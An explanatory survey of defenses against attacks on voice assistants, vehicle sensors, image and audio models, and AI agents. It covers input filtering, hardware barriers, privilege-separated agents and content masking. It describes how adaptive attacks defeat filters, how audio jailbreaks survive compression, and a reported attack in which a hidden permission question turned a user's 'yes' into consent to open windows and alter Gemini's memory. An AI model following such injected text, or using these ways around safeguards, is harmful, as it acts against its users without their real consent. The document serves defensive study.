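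Measuring the model's attention worked much better, as the table shows. Precision is the share of alarms that were real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that set off an alarm.

| Attacker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't know about the attention detector | 98% | 93% |
| Designed the attack to avoid it | 90% | 69% |

To avoid the detector, the attacker made the recording draw less attention, which lowered the attack's success rate by at most 10 percentage points. The detector still caught most attacks, so it would make attacking riskier. But it missed almost a third of them, and it needs access to the model's internals.

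A system can also ask the speaker a simple random question before carrying out an important command, as Sugawara and colleagues suggest. An attacker aiming a laser through a closed window probably couldn't hear the question, and so couldn't answer it. This defense works only if the attacker can't hear the device, because a machine that hears the question can now answer it in a natural voice. The question also makes the assistant slower to use.

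Recognizing the owner's voice is a weaker check. The phones and tablets in the laser experiments checked the speaker's voice only on the wake phrase, such as "Hey Siri", and accepted any voice for the rest of the command. The researchers used an online speech synthesizer with 18 English voices and found a voice that passed as the owner's on all four devices they tried. A system that perfectly detected synthetic speech would still accept a live person speaking through a tube.

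### Do several sensors agree?

Another defense compares sensors and rejects a signal that only one of them registers. Speech reaches all of a smart speaker's microphones, while a narrow laser beam hits only one. Sugawara and colleagues therefore suggested ignoring commands that reach only one microphone, but warned that a wide beam or several lasers might defeat the check.

Shi and colleagues tested this on newer devices, many of which respond only if more than half of their microphones pick up the command. Widening the beam alone did not wake devices that compare their microphones, but using a separate beam for each microphone did. The improved attack worked on all 29 device models they report, including the iPhone 15 and the control panel of a Tesla Model Y. Comparing microphones made the attack harder but didn't stop an attacker who could reach all of them.

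Agreement may be more useful when the sensors measure different things. Nagata and colleagues compare the movement calculated from a car's LiDAR data with the movement measured by its inertial sensors. If the LiDAR data suggest a sideways jump that the inertial sensors did not measure, something is wrong. They report that this method accurately detects false LiDAR returns, including those from their own improved attack, and reduces the resulting position error.

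But sound can interfere with inertial sensors. Sugawara and colleagues review earlier work in which one sound attack disrupted motion sensors on drones and another precisely controlled the readings of accelerometers, which measure changes in speed. A third misled software that combines several motion sensors. Someone who wanted to defeat the LiDAR check could try to attack both kinds of sensor together, but they would have to make the false readings match.

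Cameras and radar can also help a car that has lost its LiDAR data, but Sato and colleagues consider combining sensors "far from being sufficient" as a defense today. Many self-driving cars rely so heavily on LiDAR that the other sensors may not outweigh it. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on vehicles, lists LiDAR's dominance as one of the conditions under which hiding an object leads to a collision. Giving the cameras more weight might prevent the collision, but it would make the car more vulnerable to attacks on cameras.

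Detecting an attack may be easier than recovering from it. Flooding a LiDAR produces a distinctive random pattern, which Sato and colleagues expect software to recognize fairly easily. The car must then decide what to do without a reliable view of the road. The researchers suggest slowing down, but consider safe recovery in general an open problem. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that the usual LiDAR output contains almost no information about the scene after such an attack. It proposes reconstructing what the attack hid from the sensor's fuller raw signal.

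### Can hardware block the signal?

A physical barrier has an advantage over a detector because it doesn't have to recognize the attack. If the unwanted energy never reaches the sensor, the attacker can't use it, however well they know the defense. To block inaudible sound, the barrier must come before the part of the microphone that turns it into false speech. *MetaGuardian* (2025) notes that adding a filter there is difficult because manufacturers usually seal the microphone and its circuits into one chip. It proposes a passive acoustic cover that fits over an existing device and weakens the attacker's signals while letting ordinary speech through.

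An attack that uses light can work even when the light has no straight path to the microphone. Light seems easier to block than sound because it mostly can't travel around corners, and Sugawara and colleagues proposed an opaque barrier in front of the membrane but did not test one. Shi and colleagues later successfully attacked phones in which sound reaches the microphone through a bent channel. They suspect that some light reflects off the channel's walls and that the walls also produce sound when the flickering beam hits them.

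Shi and colleagues also placed plastic sheets in front of a device. Clear plastic failed to stop the attack at any thickness they tried. Colored plastic stopped it completely in several cases, but only when it absorbed that laser's light, so an attacker could respond by changing the laser's color. They therefore recommend combining a bent channel, light-absorbing walls and a filter, preferably a black one that absorbs every color. The combination addresses each route they identified, but they base the recommendation on tests of separate parts and don't report attacking a finished microphone with all three.

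Manufacturers have made some changes. IFSEC Global quotes Sara Rampazzi, one of the *Light Commands* researchers, as saying that Amazon updated Alexa to prevent repeated PIN guessing. Newer devices also have a cover that makes the microphone harder to find and hit, though Rampazzi didn't know whether the laser attack was the reason. The 2024 attacks on newer devices suggest that such covers don't always keep light out.

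To create a convincing false wall, an attacker has to know where the LiDAR sensor will fire next. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, which Sato and colleagues say makes the necessary synchronization virtually impossible. Random timing doesn't prevent flooding, because flooding doesn't require synchronization.

Pulse fingerprinting makes flooding harder but not impossible, because an attacker who sends enough pulses will match the pattern by chance. A more complex pattern would be harder to match, but the sensor would have to emit more laser energy, and too much could injure people's eyes.

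## Does filtering or compressing the input before the model reads it help?

Filtering or compressing the input stops many attacks that weren't designed to evade it, but attackers who know about the defense can usually get past it. Transcribing speech removes the most from the input, including tone of voice and hidden noise, but persuasive stories and transcription errors still reach the language model.

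These filters discard detail that people don't need but an attack may depend on. A program can round an image's colors to fewer levels or compress it as a JPEG, which gave modest protection in most of the image-size experiments. Audio compression drops sounds that listeners would hardly notice, and a band limit removes whole ranges of frequencies. Added noise instead masks faint changes. A developer can put any of these in front of an existing model without retraining it.

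### Fewer colors, fewer attacks?

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argued that models accept far more possible inputs than they need, which gives attackers more inputs to exploit. Rounding each color value from the usual 8 bits (256 levels) to b bits leaves 2ᵇ levels, so many small changes disappear. They also smoothed images, for example by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbors, which removes large changes to a few pixels.

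They used these filters mainly to detect attacks. Squeezing an honest picture should barely affect a classifier's answer, while squeezing an altered one may change it completely. If pᵢ(x) is the probability the classifier gives to label i for picture x, and g(x) is the squeezed picture, the detector calculates

score = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(g(x))|

The score is 0 if the two answers agree exactly and 2 if the classifier gives 100% probability to a different label each time. Xu and colleagues set the alarm level so that about 5% of ordinary pictures would exceed it. With several filters combined, the detector caught 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits (MNIST), 85% on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 86% on larger ones (ImageNet).

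Those figures cover eleven known attacks, none designed to evade the detector. Even so, the detector caught only 21% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that used the "fast" method, the simple one that survived printing best. Xu and colleagues suspect that this method makes changes too large for squeezing to remove.

Within months, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) reported attacks on feature squeezing made with full knowledge of how it worked. The table shows the results for pictures of digits when the only defense was reducing the number of brightness levels. Distortion is the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures.

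| Brightness levels | Images successfully attacked | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (no squeezing) | 100% | 1.38 |
| 8 | 100% | 1.43 |
| 4 | 99% | 1.69 |
| 2 | 100% | 3.86 |

Rounding each pixel to black or white nearly tripled the distortion an attacker needed, from a typical change of about 5% of the brightness range per pixel to 14%, but the attack still succeeded on every image. Smoothing didn't help, and the strongest smoothing made the attack easier. The combined detector also failed on every image. Getting past it took 23% more distortion than getting past black-and-white rounding alone for digits, but less than getting past color rounding alone for CIFAR-10 photographs.

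Xu and colleagues replied by running the new attack on their own digit classifier with a much stricter alarm level. The attack succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong label counted, and took about 60 times as long as the attack it was based on. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit, producing pictures that a person would find suspicious. When they limited each pixel's change to 30% of the brightness range, the success rate fell to 1%.

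That defense works on digits because most pixels in a scanned digit are already close to black or white, so rounding to two levels undoes any change smaller than about half the range. Photographs need their intermediate shades, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a detector that used only two levels per color caught about 1% of attacks. The 30% limit also matters only if a person is looking at the images.

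Attackers could also sometimes evade the detector without a method designed for it. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run at higher strength, evaded feature squeezing on both digits and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion.

### Hiding the way is not blocking it

In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested JPEG compression, fewer color levels, and more elaborate filters such as image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean ones. Their best defense stopped 60% of strong attacks by people with partial knowledge of the system and 90% of strong black-box attacks.

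They gave two reasons the filters helped. An attacker usually calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's answer, and that calculation fails when a filter rounds values or swaps patches. Some filters are also random, so the attacker can't predict exactly what the model will receive.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that attacks can still work when the filter is non-differentiable or random. A filter's output has to resemble its input, or the model couldn't use it. An attacker can therefore run the real filter but calculate each change to the input as if the filter had done nothing. The direction of each change is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. If the filter is random, the attacker averages the calculation over many runs of the filter.

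With these methods, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by the strongest of Guo and colleagues' filters to 0%, and made it give whichever wrong label they chose. They used the smallest alteration that Guo and colleagues had considered. Of nine defenses in papers accepted by one 2018 conference, seven relied on obstructing the attacker's calculation, and six of those failed completely and one partly.

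Averaging should also work against a defense that simply adds noise to the picture, for the same reason, though none of the nine defenses did this. One defense randomly resized and padded each picture. Its designers reported 32.8% accuracy against their own strongest attack, and they thought that attacking over a larger range of these random choices would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

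Putting a filter g in front of a model f creates a new model, f(g(x)), in which f receives fewer distinct inputs. The new model is secure only if none of those inputs fools f. Defense-GAN, which has been partly broken, shows how hard this is. It replaces each picture of a digit with the closest one that an image generator can produce, which should leave only natural-looking digits. Athalye and colleagues found altered digits that the generator could produce and the classifier still mislabeled. A perfect filter would have passed them unchanged. The real filter's imperfections changed many of them, and a second attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

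These attackers had full access to the model and knew how the filter worked. An attacker who can only submit pictures and see labels would find it harder to defeat the filter, and Athalye and colleagues accept that quilting may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works. Guo and colleagues' 90% may therefore still be relevant to a service that keeps its model private, at least until an attacker builds a good enough copy.

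Researchers responded by testing their defenses against adaptive attacks, which almost nobody had done in 2017 and nearly everyone did by 2020. Even so, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got around all thirteen recent defenses they examined, including one for audio. Their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, but each had to be carefully fitted to its target, and no single approach would have beaten all thirteen. They don't say that the underlying techniques are worthless, and in some cases they only reduced accuracy below the claimed level. Still, a designer's failure to break their own filter is weak evidence that it will withstand attacks by others.

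### Does audio compression remove hidden commands?

Compression looked more promising for sound. Internet calls, voice messages and streamed music nearly all pass through a codec, a program that compresses audio and then restores an approximation of it. In tests by Sadasivan and colleagues, compression stopped noises that otherwise made a model write a phrase the attacker had chosen. Noise reduction was less reliable. At full strength, it stopped the attack when a phone had recorded the noise in a room, but the attack still worked 70% of the time with the original audio file.

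*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers defended against hidden changes in audio. Some re-encoded recordings as MP3 to strip the changes out, and others flagged a recording if its transcript changed after processing. The paper then presents an attack designed to survive compression. It alters the compact description that a neural network codec makes of a recording, rather than altering the sound wave directly. The attacker also tunes the attack on audio compressed to various degrees with Opus, a codec common in internet calls.

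In one scenario, an attacker sends a bank's voice agent an ordinary-sounding request with a hidden alteration meant to make the agent write a forbidden reply, such as confirming a transfer. The attack counted as successful only if the agent wrote that exact reply. Without compression, it worked on 88% of 50 recordings for Qwen2-Audio, 82% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 44% for Audio Flamingo 3. The table shows the results after compression. Lower bitrates, in kilobits per second, mean heavier compression. The last column is for an attack that altered the sound wave directly but was trained in the same way to survive Opus compression.

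| Compression | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Audio Flamingo 3 | Sound-wave attack on Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 128 | 88% | 82% | 48% | 26% |
| Opus, 64 | 80% | 76% | 40% | 24% |
| Opus, 32 | 50% | 62% | 14% | 16% |
| Opus, 16 | 10% | 36% | 2% | 2% |
| MP3, 128 | 88% | 82% | 38% | 24% |
| MP3, 64 | 74% | 80% | 24% | 22% |
| AAC, 128 | 2% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| AAC, 64 | 2% | 54% | 0% | 0% |

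Moderate compression with Opus or MP3 had little effect on the new attack on the two Qwen models, but heavy compression had much more. AAC, another common format, stopped the attack almost completely on two of the three models, even when the attacker made stronger changes. Roh and colleagues think AAC happens to discard the frequencies that this attack uses in speech, and the attack got through AAC much better when they hid it in music. But the attacker had prepared only for Opus, and this kind of result has often failed to last.

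In a test on music, an attack made without regard to compression worked every time on the original files but never after they were compressed with the Opus audio codec at 32 kilobits per second or below. A version prepared for compression still worked up to 60% of the time at those bitrates.

Roh and colleagues conclude that the sound-wave attack did badly because compression removed it. Their figures only partly support this, because the attack's success rate barely rose as compression became lighter, from 24% at 64 kilobits per second to 26% at 192. The attack may have been weaker to begin with.

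Their attack has limits that matter more to a bank. It requires full access to the target model, and a recording made for one of the three models didn't work on the others. The model also received the recording as a digital file rather than hearing it played aloud. The changes had about a quarter of the power of the original speech, so a listener might notice them, though the words remained easy to understand.

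The heaviest Opus setting still passes 16,000 bits per second, about 400 times the rate at which speech conveys linguistic information. A codec keeps the sound that matters to human hearing, and much of that has nothing to do with the words. Roh and colleagues found that 88% of their alteration's energy lay below 4 kilohertz, where codecs preserve sound most faithfully, compared with 70% for the sound-wave attack. Within any given frequency range, the codec affected both alterations about equally. The new attack survived because more of it lay in the part of the signal that a model needs to understand speech.

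### Would removing some frequencies help?

A band limit barely affects users if speech doesn't need the frequencies it removes. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) studies attacks that use sound too low in pitch to hear, and tests low-frequency suppression as one of its defenses. A filter can reasonably discard such sound, and it can also discard ultrasound if it acts before the microphone turns the ultrasound into false speech. Attacks within the frequency range of the voice are harder to filter out.

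Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, studied an attack that adds a faint sound to a spoken harmful request. The attack raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 77% on 520 requests. When they removed any one of eight frequency bands from the added sound, leaving the speech untouched, the success rate fell to between 5% and 29%.

The attack was therefore spread across the frequency spectrum. Removing the highest band weakened it most, but that band also contained the most energy from the added sound, and bands with more of that energy generally mattered more. When the researchers redrew the bands to contain equal energy, removing any one of them cut the attack's success rate to between 7% and 16%.

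Losing almost any part of the attack ruined it, but this may overstate how well a band limit works as a defense, because the attacker hadn't planned for the loss. In a small follow-up with 20 requests, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the attack to use only some frequencies. It succeeded 0% of the time with one band, 25% with another, and 40% with both. With a random half or so of the spectrum, it succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the whole spectrum.

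An attack can also survive a continuous cut in frequency, which might be harder to work around than random gaps. The heaviest Opus compression that Roh and colleagues tested removes most sound above about 4 kilohertz, roughly the upper half of what these models receive, and their attack still succeeded 36% of the time on Qwen2.5-Omni. Chen and colleagues warn that they removed frequencies only from the added sound. A real filter would have to remove them from the speech too, and they didn't measure how much harder the speech would then be to understand.

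### Transcription is the strongest filter

Transcription discards far more than any codec does, because only the words reach the language model. Anything else in the sound can affect the model only by changing the transcript.

MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), the university's account of its own researchers' work, reports that small alterations to harmful spoken requests made Qwen2-Audio answer them 76% to 82% of the time and LLaMA-Omni 89% to 93%. The corresponding text models refused when they received transcripts of the same requests, which shows that the danger came from the sound rather than the words.

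The comparison probably makes transcription look more effective than it is, since the attackers designed their alterations for the audio models and didn't try to make a transcriber write something else. The alterations may also not account for all of the LLaMA-Omni figure. MBZUAI says the models refused harmful requests in unaltered speech, but Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni answered 41% of such requests.

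Broader tests support the same conclusion. *JALMBench* (2025) found that attacks made in the audio itself generally succeeded against audio-language models more often than text jailbreaks read aloud did. Transcribing the input first would remove much of what makes the more successful attacks work. The benchmark also found some audio-language models, including GPT-4o-Audio, robust against most attacks, so direct audio input isn't always a serious weakness.

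Attackers of systems that transcribe speech have mostly used words instead. *From Prompt to Perturbation* (2025) explains that early attacks on these systems used a speech synthesizer to read typed jailbreaks aloud, because a text model still does the reasoning. In the experiments on theatrical delivery, the stories often worked as text too, so transcription would have removed only what the voice added.

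Transcription would also only partly stop the varied speech that worked best in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, because a multilingual transcriber would pass on the requests that the attack had translated into other languages.

The transcriber is itself a model that an attacker can target. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) describes an attack that listens to someone speaking, uses a language model to predict their next words, and plays interfering sound in real time. It raised the share of words the transcriber got wrong from 2% to more than 35%, about three times the damage of the best earlier attack of this kind. Errors at that rate would make a voice assistant useless or lead it to misunderstand its owner, but the attack doesn't let the attacker choose the words in the transcript.

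An attacker may also be able to choose the words in the transcript. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* uses as a comparison an older attack that makes the speech recognizer DeepSpeech write a phrase of the attacker's choice. If that works on the transcriber in use, the language model receives the phrase as ordinary text. A perplexity filter might catch a garbled transcript but would probably pass a fluent instruction. The attacker can still send only words, though, so the language model faces the same risks as one that takes typed input.

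### What do ordinary users lose?

Filters can also worsen a model's responses to harmless input. When MBZUAI researchers removed noise from Qwen2-Audio's input, the model became safer, but its conversation quality score on harmless recordings fell from 6.77 to 6.28. They got better results by cleaning up some of the model's internal activations, using a denoised copy of the recording as a guide. This stopped nearly 99% of the attacks and left the quality score at 6.80 or slightly above, but responses took about three times as much computing time. The researchers tested this defense on recordings that had already jailbroken the undefended model, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would stop attacks designed to get past it.

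Detectors have a different drawback, because they reject some legitimate inputs outright. A detector based on feature squeezing raised false alarms on 4% of digits, 5% of CIFAR-10 photographs and 8% of ImageNet photographs.

With transcription, the assistant can no longer hear that a caller is frightened or joking, and it can recover from a wrong transcript only by asking again. If the transcriber makes more mistakes with a particular accent, callers with that accent are affected more. An average quality score can hide this, and neither MBZUAI's figures nor Roh and colleagues' results separate speakers by accent or connection quality. Heavy compression, which weakened the new attack most, might cause the most trouble for callers whose speech is already degraded by a poor connection.

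## When does restricting input stop an attack outright?

Restricting input stops an attack outright when the attacker's input can't reach the part of a system that takes commands, or reaches it only in a form too simple to express a command. Telephone companies used the first approach to stop callers from controlling their exchanges. Some recent AI agents use the second. It cut prompt injection to zero in tests, but an attacker can still feed these agents false information.

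### Commands on the voice line

In the 1960s, a caller could make free calls by playing a particular tone into an American telephone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced this tone. The trick worked because exchanges controlled calls by sending each other tones over the same circuits that carried conversations, and the equipment couldn't distinguish an exchange's tones from a customer's.

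Limiting callers to sounds that people can make would not have helped, because some callers learned to whistle the tone unaided. AT&T could change the tones, make them more complex or try to keep them secret, but callers could then look for the ones that worked.

The lasting solution was to move the control signals off the voice line. *Common Channel Interoffice Signaling* (Ritchie and Menard, 1978) describes a new system that linked exchanges in Madison and Chicago in May 1976. It sent control signals over a separate data link that carried no customer calls, so callers could no longer control the exchange by whistling.

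Fraud was only one reason for the change. The old signals were also slow, accounting for most of the 10 to 20 seconds it could take to connect a call through several exchanges. They could convey few kinds of message and needed expensive equipment at both ends of every voice channel. Replacing them took years. Ritchie and Menard expected the new system to cover about 80% of the circuits between long-distance exchanges by 1985, so the old trick could still work on some of the rest.

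Schneier on Security traces prompt injection to the same mixing of data and commands. But the telephone solution is hard to copy, because the text a model reads is supposed to affect what it does. For example, a user may want an agent to read a manual and follow its steps. The essay suggests using narrower systems where they are good enough. A traffic camera that can only read license plates can't obey a written sign, but one that uses a general vision-language model might.

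### Keep the input simple enough to check

Language-theoretic security is an approach to software design that treats all the inputs a program accepts as a language, with a grammar that determines whether an input is valid. In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argue that designers should keep this language simple enough for a program to check every input before acting on it.

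Some input languages are much harder to check than others. A program can check a date in a fixed format by reading one character at a time and tracking only its position. A formula with nested brackets is harder to check because the program must also track which brackets are still open. The hardest languages can express any computation. Deciding whether an input in such a language is valid can be as hard as the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish running. No general method can solve that problem, so further work on the checking program cannot make it reliable.

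Checking whether an input is allowed can be easy even when there are too many allowed inputs to test one by one. There are 10³⁰ possible strings of thirty digits, but a few lines of code can confirm that an input has thirty digits and nothing else.

Simplifying the language a database accepts can stop an attack outright. Many programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a piece of SQL into a form field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Developers often tried to prevent this by banning suspicious patterns, but their pattern-matching tools were not powerful enough to recognize everything SQL can express. Sassaman and colleagues recommend defining the small part of SQL that an application needs and rejecting everything else, which they say completely prevents SQL injection.

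The program also has to finish checking its input before it acts on any of it. *Shotgun parsers in the cross-hairs* (Bratus and Patterson, 2012) describes the "deadliest" pattern as one where developers scatter input checks throughout the code that does the work. A program built this way may act on the first half of a message before it finds a problem in the second. Slides from the security conference Troopers (2015) recommend scanning a message to the end before taking any action, if a full check requires it.

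This advice conflicts with how many programmers understood an old rule of internet design, to be liberal in what they accept from others. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, partly blame misreadings of that rule for the internet's poor security.

Even a careful check can fail if two programs interpret the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues give an example using the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An attacker could list several site names on one certificate, with their own first and a bank's later. One widely used program read only the first name, so the certificate passed its check, but some browsers also accepted it as proof that the attacker's site was the bank's.

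Ordinary language is very hard to check in this way because no grammar separates sentences that inform a language model from sentences that instruct it. "The next step is to delete the old files" could do either. Transcribing speech doesn't solve the problem, because a transcript is still free text. A designer can instead keep free text away from the model that takes actions.

### One model reads, another acts

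In 2023, the programmer Simon Willison proposed using two language models, one to read untrusted text and another to choose actions. The second model can pass on the first model's results but can't read them. This works for summarizing e-mail, because the second model can show the user a summary without reading it, but not for tasks where the right action depends on the text's content.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let a small amount of information through. Their method has four steps:

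1. The designer decides what the acting model needs to know and creates a form with a field for each item. A field can hold a whole number, a decimal number, a yes-or-no value or one item from a fixed list that the designer has checked.
2. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text and fills in the form. It can safely read anything because it doesn't choose the agent's actions.
3. Software makes sure that the output fits the form.
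4. A "privileged" model, which can use tools, reads the form but never the original text, and decides what to do.

Even an attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can only choose which permitted values go on the form, so they can't add new instructions for the privileged model.

A form can include a list, such as several possible meeting times, but the designer has to limit its length. Otherwise, an attacker could spell out an instruction with one number per letter, and the privileged model might decode and obey it. A single number with no upper limit creates the same risk, since a long enough number can encode any text. Jacob and colleagues' claim that a number can't contain a command is therefore true only if the number's range is small or the privileged model never tries to decode it.

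The researchers tested the method on three agents, each with and without the defense:

- **Shopping.** The agent looked for products that matched 500 requests in a simulated store. The quarantined model gave each customer review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supported the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model received only the median scores and the number of reviews. The attacker added text to a review to stop the agent from buying the product.
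- **Calendar scheduling.** The agent arranged meetings by e-mail for 100 pairs of simulated people. The quarantined model turned the other person's e-mails into a list of one-hour time slots. The attacker was the other person, who tried to get private details from the user's calendar.
- **Bug fixing.** The agent repaired 180 real bugs in published software. The quarantined model turned each bug report into a form listing the type of bug, the size of the repair, and the files and lines to examine. The attacker added text to the report telling the agent to create an unrelated file.

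| Agent | Tasks completed without the defense | Tasks completed with it | Attack success without the defense | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The researchers measured task completion without any attack. For shopping, the attack success rate covers only products that the agent normally chose, and an attack counted as successful if the agent visited the product's page but then picked something else.

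Only the bug-fixing agent became less useful, because a bug report is much harder to reduce to a form. Two scores capture most of what a shopper needs from a review, and a meeting time is already an item on a list. But a bug report explains in words what the software does wrong and what it should do instead. The form could specify a bug type from a list of about 50 and identify particular lines of code, but it couldn't include that explanation.

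The researchers recovered some of this information indirectly. A separate model, which was given the form and the code but not the report, wrote three repair plans. A quarantined model that had read the report then chose the best plan and returned only its number. Even so, GPT-5.2 fixed 45% of the bugs with the defense and 68% without it, a drop of about a third. Jacob and colleagues point out that 45% is close to the 48% that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved without a defense, but comparing GPT-5.2 with and without the defense is a better measure of the defense's effect on performance.

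The attacks used fixed texts, so the zeros alone would be weak evidence. The stronger reason to trust the defense is that the privileged model never receives the attacker's text. Training a model to ignore injections lets it keep reading free text but doesn't provide this kind of guarantee. *SecPO* (October 2026) describes a newly trained model against which the best of three adaptive attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for an earlier trained model.

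The two-model guarantee covers only the text the designer sends through quarantine. In the shopping test, the privileged model still read the rest of each product page, including the description. If outside sellers write the descriptions, a dishonest seller could include an instruction in one.

Each task also needs its own form, and the one for bug reports took considerable testing to develop. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) presents similar designs as a trade-off between usefulness and security. They suit agents with a known job better than general assistants, because the designers of a general assistant can't predict what information it will need.

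### Hiding the untrusted parts of a web page

Web agents have a further problem because they have to see a page to know where to click, and the page may mix the site's own buttons with text from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) proposes using software to replace reviews, comments and other untrusted content with labeled placeholders before the agent sees the page.

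If the agent needs information that a placeholder hides, it sends a question to a quarantined model and specifies the type of answer. The answer can be yes or no, a number within a stated range, a date, or one of up to ten options. Unlike in the earlier method, the designer doesn't have to decide in advance what information the agent will need. The agent can send at most five questions about each hidden item per task. Without such limits, the agent might reconstruct hidden text letter by letter and be exposed to any instructions in it. Five choices among ten options convey about 17 bits, roughly as much as one token of text.

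The method is guaranteed to stop hidden text from giving the agent new instructions only if the site's owner is honest, all untrusted content is labeled correctly, and the site has no bugs that let an attacker's text escape from its labeled region. Labeling doesn't have to take much work. The researchers covered all the untrusted content on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit with 15 to 30 rules per site.

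In tests on ten websites built for the purpose, with ten tasks on each, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, even when they needed information from hidden text. Masking raised the median cost per task by 5% to 84%, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because the page had less clutter to distract the agent.

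Masking caused more difficulty on GitLab, a real website where programmers store and discuss code. Agents gave up on four of 41 kinds of task because those tasks required free text, such as a contributor's name or e-mail address. The researchers added an exception for such cases. If an agent reports that it can't complete a task, the quarantined model may answer the agent's question in free text, but the user must approve the answer first. The user sees the question, the hidden content and the proposed answer, which they can edit or reject. With this exception, the agents completed as many tasks as they did without masking, but the guarantee then depends on the user noticing anything malicious.

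The researchers tested security with 12 attacks on GitLab, strengthening them because the original versions no longer worked on recent models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defense, 8% with a defensive prompt and never with masking.

A labeling mistake removes the guarantee. When the researchers deliberately labeled the text containing the attacks as trusted, the attacks' success rate rose to 6%. The rate with the defensive prompt was 8%, and the test included too few attacks to show that masking still did better.

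Such mistakes are likely if site owners don't label their own pages. The researchers had a language model work out the labels from each page's structure, with the text removed so it couldn't mislead the model. The model found every kind of untrusted content on Reddit but missed about 7% of the kinds on Booking.com and 11% on GitLab. Automatic labels may still make an agent safer, but they don't guarantee its safety.

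### A false answer can be enough

An attacker who can't give an agent instructions may still be able to give it false information. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this, since an attacker can cause the quarantined model to put false or irrelevant values on the form. They don't count this as prompt injection because the agent is still working on the user's task, but it may harm the user anyway.

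To find the worst an attacker could do with false answers, Nikolić and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to play an attacker who could make the quarantined model return any permitted value. Most of the attacks it found only made the agent less useful, for example by falsely reporting that an action had failed, but two could harm the user's security.

In one attack, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a particular project. The project names are hidden, so the agent goes down the list and asks whether each project is the right one. A false "yes" makes it invite the colleague to a project that the attacker planted. In the other attack, the agent gives a stranger access to the user's project because the stranger has registered a username similar to the intended person's. Both attacks require the attacker to guess what the user will ask for. The researchers assumed that the attacker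 could control the answers, so the exercise doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed.

Tighter limits on the answers wouldn't help here, because a yes-or-no answer is already as short as possible. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering. That would catch a planted project if the real one is also on the list. The agent can also ask the user to confirm sensitive actions.

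Combining many answers limits the effect of each one. In the masking system, the quarantined model reads each review separately, so an instruction in one review can't change how it scores the others. The shopping agent uses medians, which help for the same reason, but only if there are enough honest reviews. If a product has three reviews and the attacker wrote two, the attacker controls the median. They don't need an injection, since two fake reviews would mislead the agent much as they would a human shopper.

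With these systems, unlike with free text, the designer can still examine what each permitted value would cause the agent to do. Each review in the shopping system can produce only 121 pairs of scores, and the worst result is probably a bad purchase. If a false "yes" could transfer money, the designer would know to add another safeguard.

### What did the user agree to?

User confirmation isn't a safe defense if an attacker can change the question the user is asked. *Gemini's Secret Affair*, a June 2026 report from the security company SafeBreach, describes an attack on the voice assistant in Google's Gemini. On Android phones, the assistant could read out notifications from messaging apps, so anyone who could send the user a message could add text to the model's input.

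Google had already blocked an earlier version of the attack, in which the attacker's text told Gemini to do something the next time the user said a word such as "yes" or "thanks". When SafeBreach tried this again, Gemini refused every time. By trial and error, SafeBreach worked out that a security check probably compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output. If Gemini had asked for permission and the user had said "yes", the check allowed the action.

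The new attack made Gemini ask two questions. In one, it asked for permission to carry out the attacker's action, either in a language the user didn't know or as on-screen text that it didn't read aloud. The other was harmless, and the user could hear and understand it. When the user said "yes" to the harmless question, the system treated the answer as consent to the attacker's action.

In demonstrations, the attack opened a home's internet-connected windows, made a phone join a video call, and saved a false name for the user in Gemini's long-term memory. SafeBreach told Google about the problem in August 2025, and in November Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. According to The Hacker News (2026), Google made the fix on its own servers, and there is no evidence that anyone used the technique against real users.

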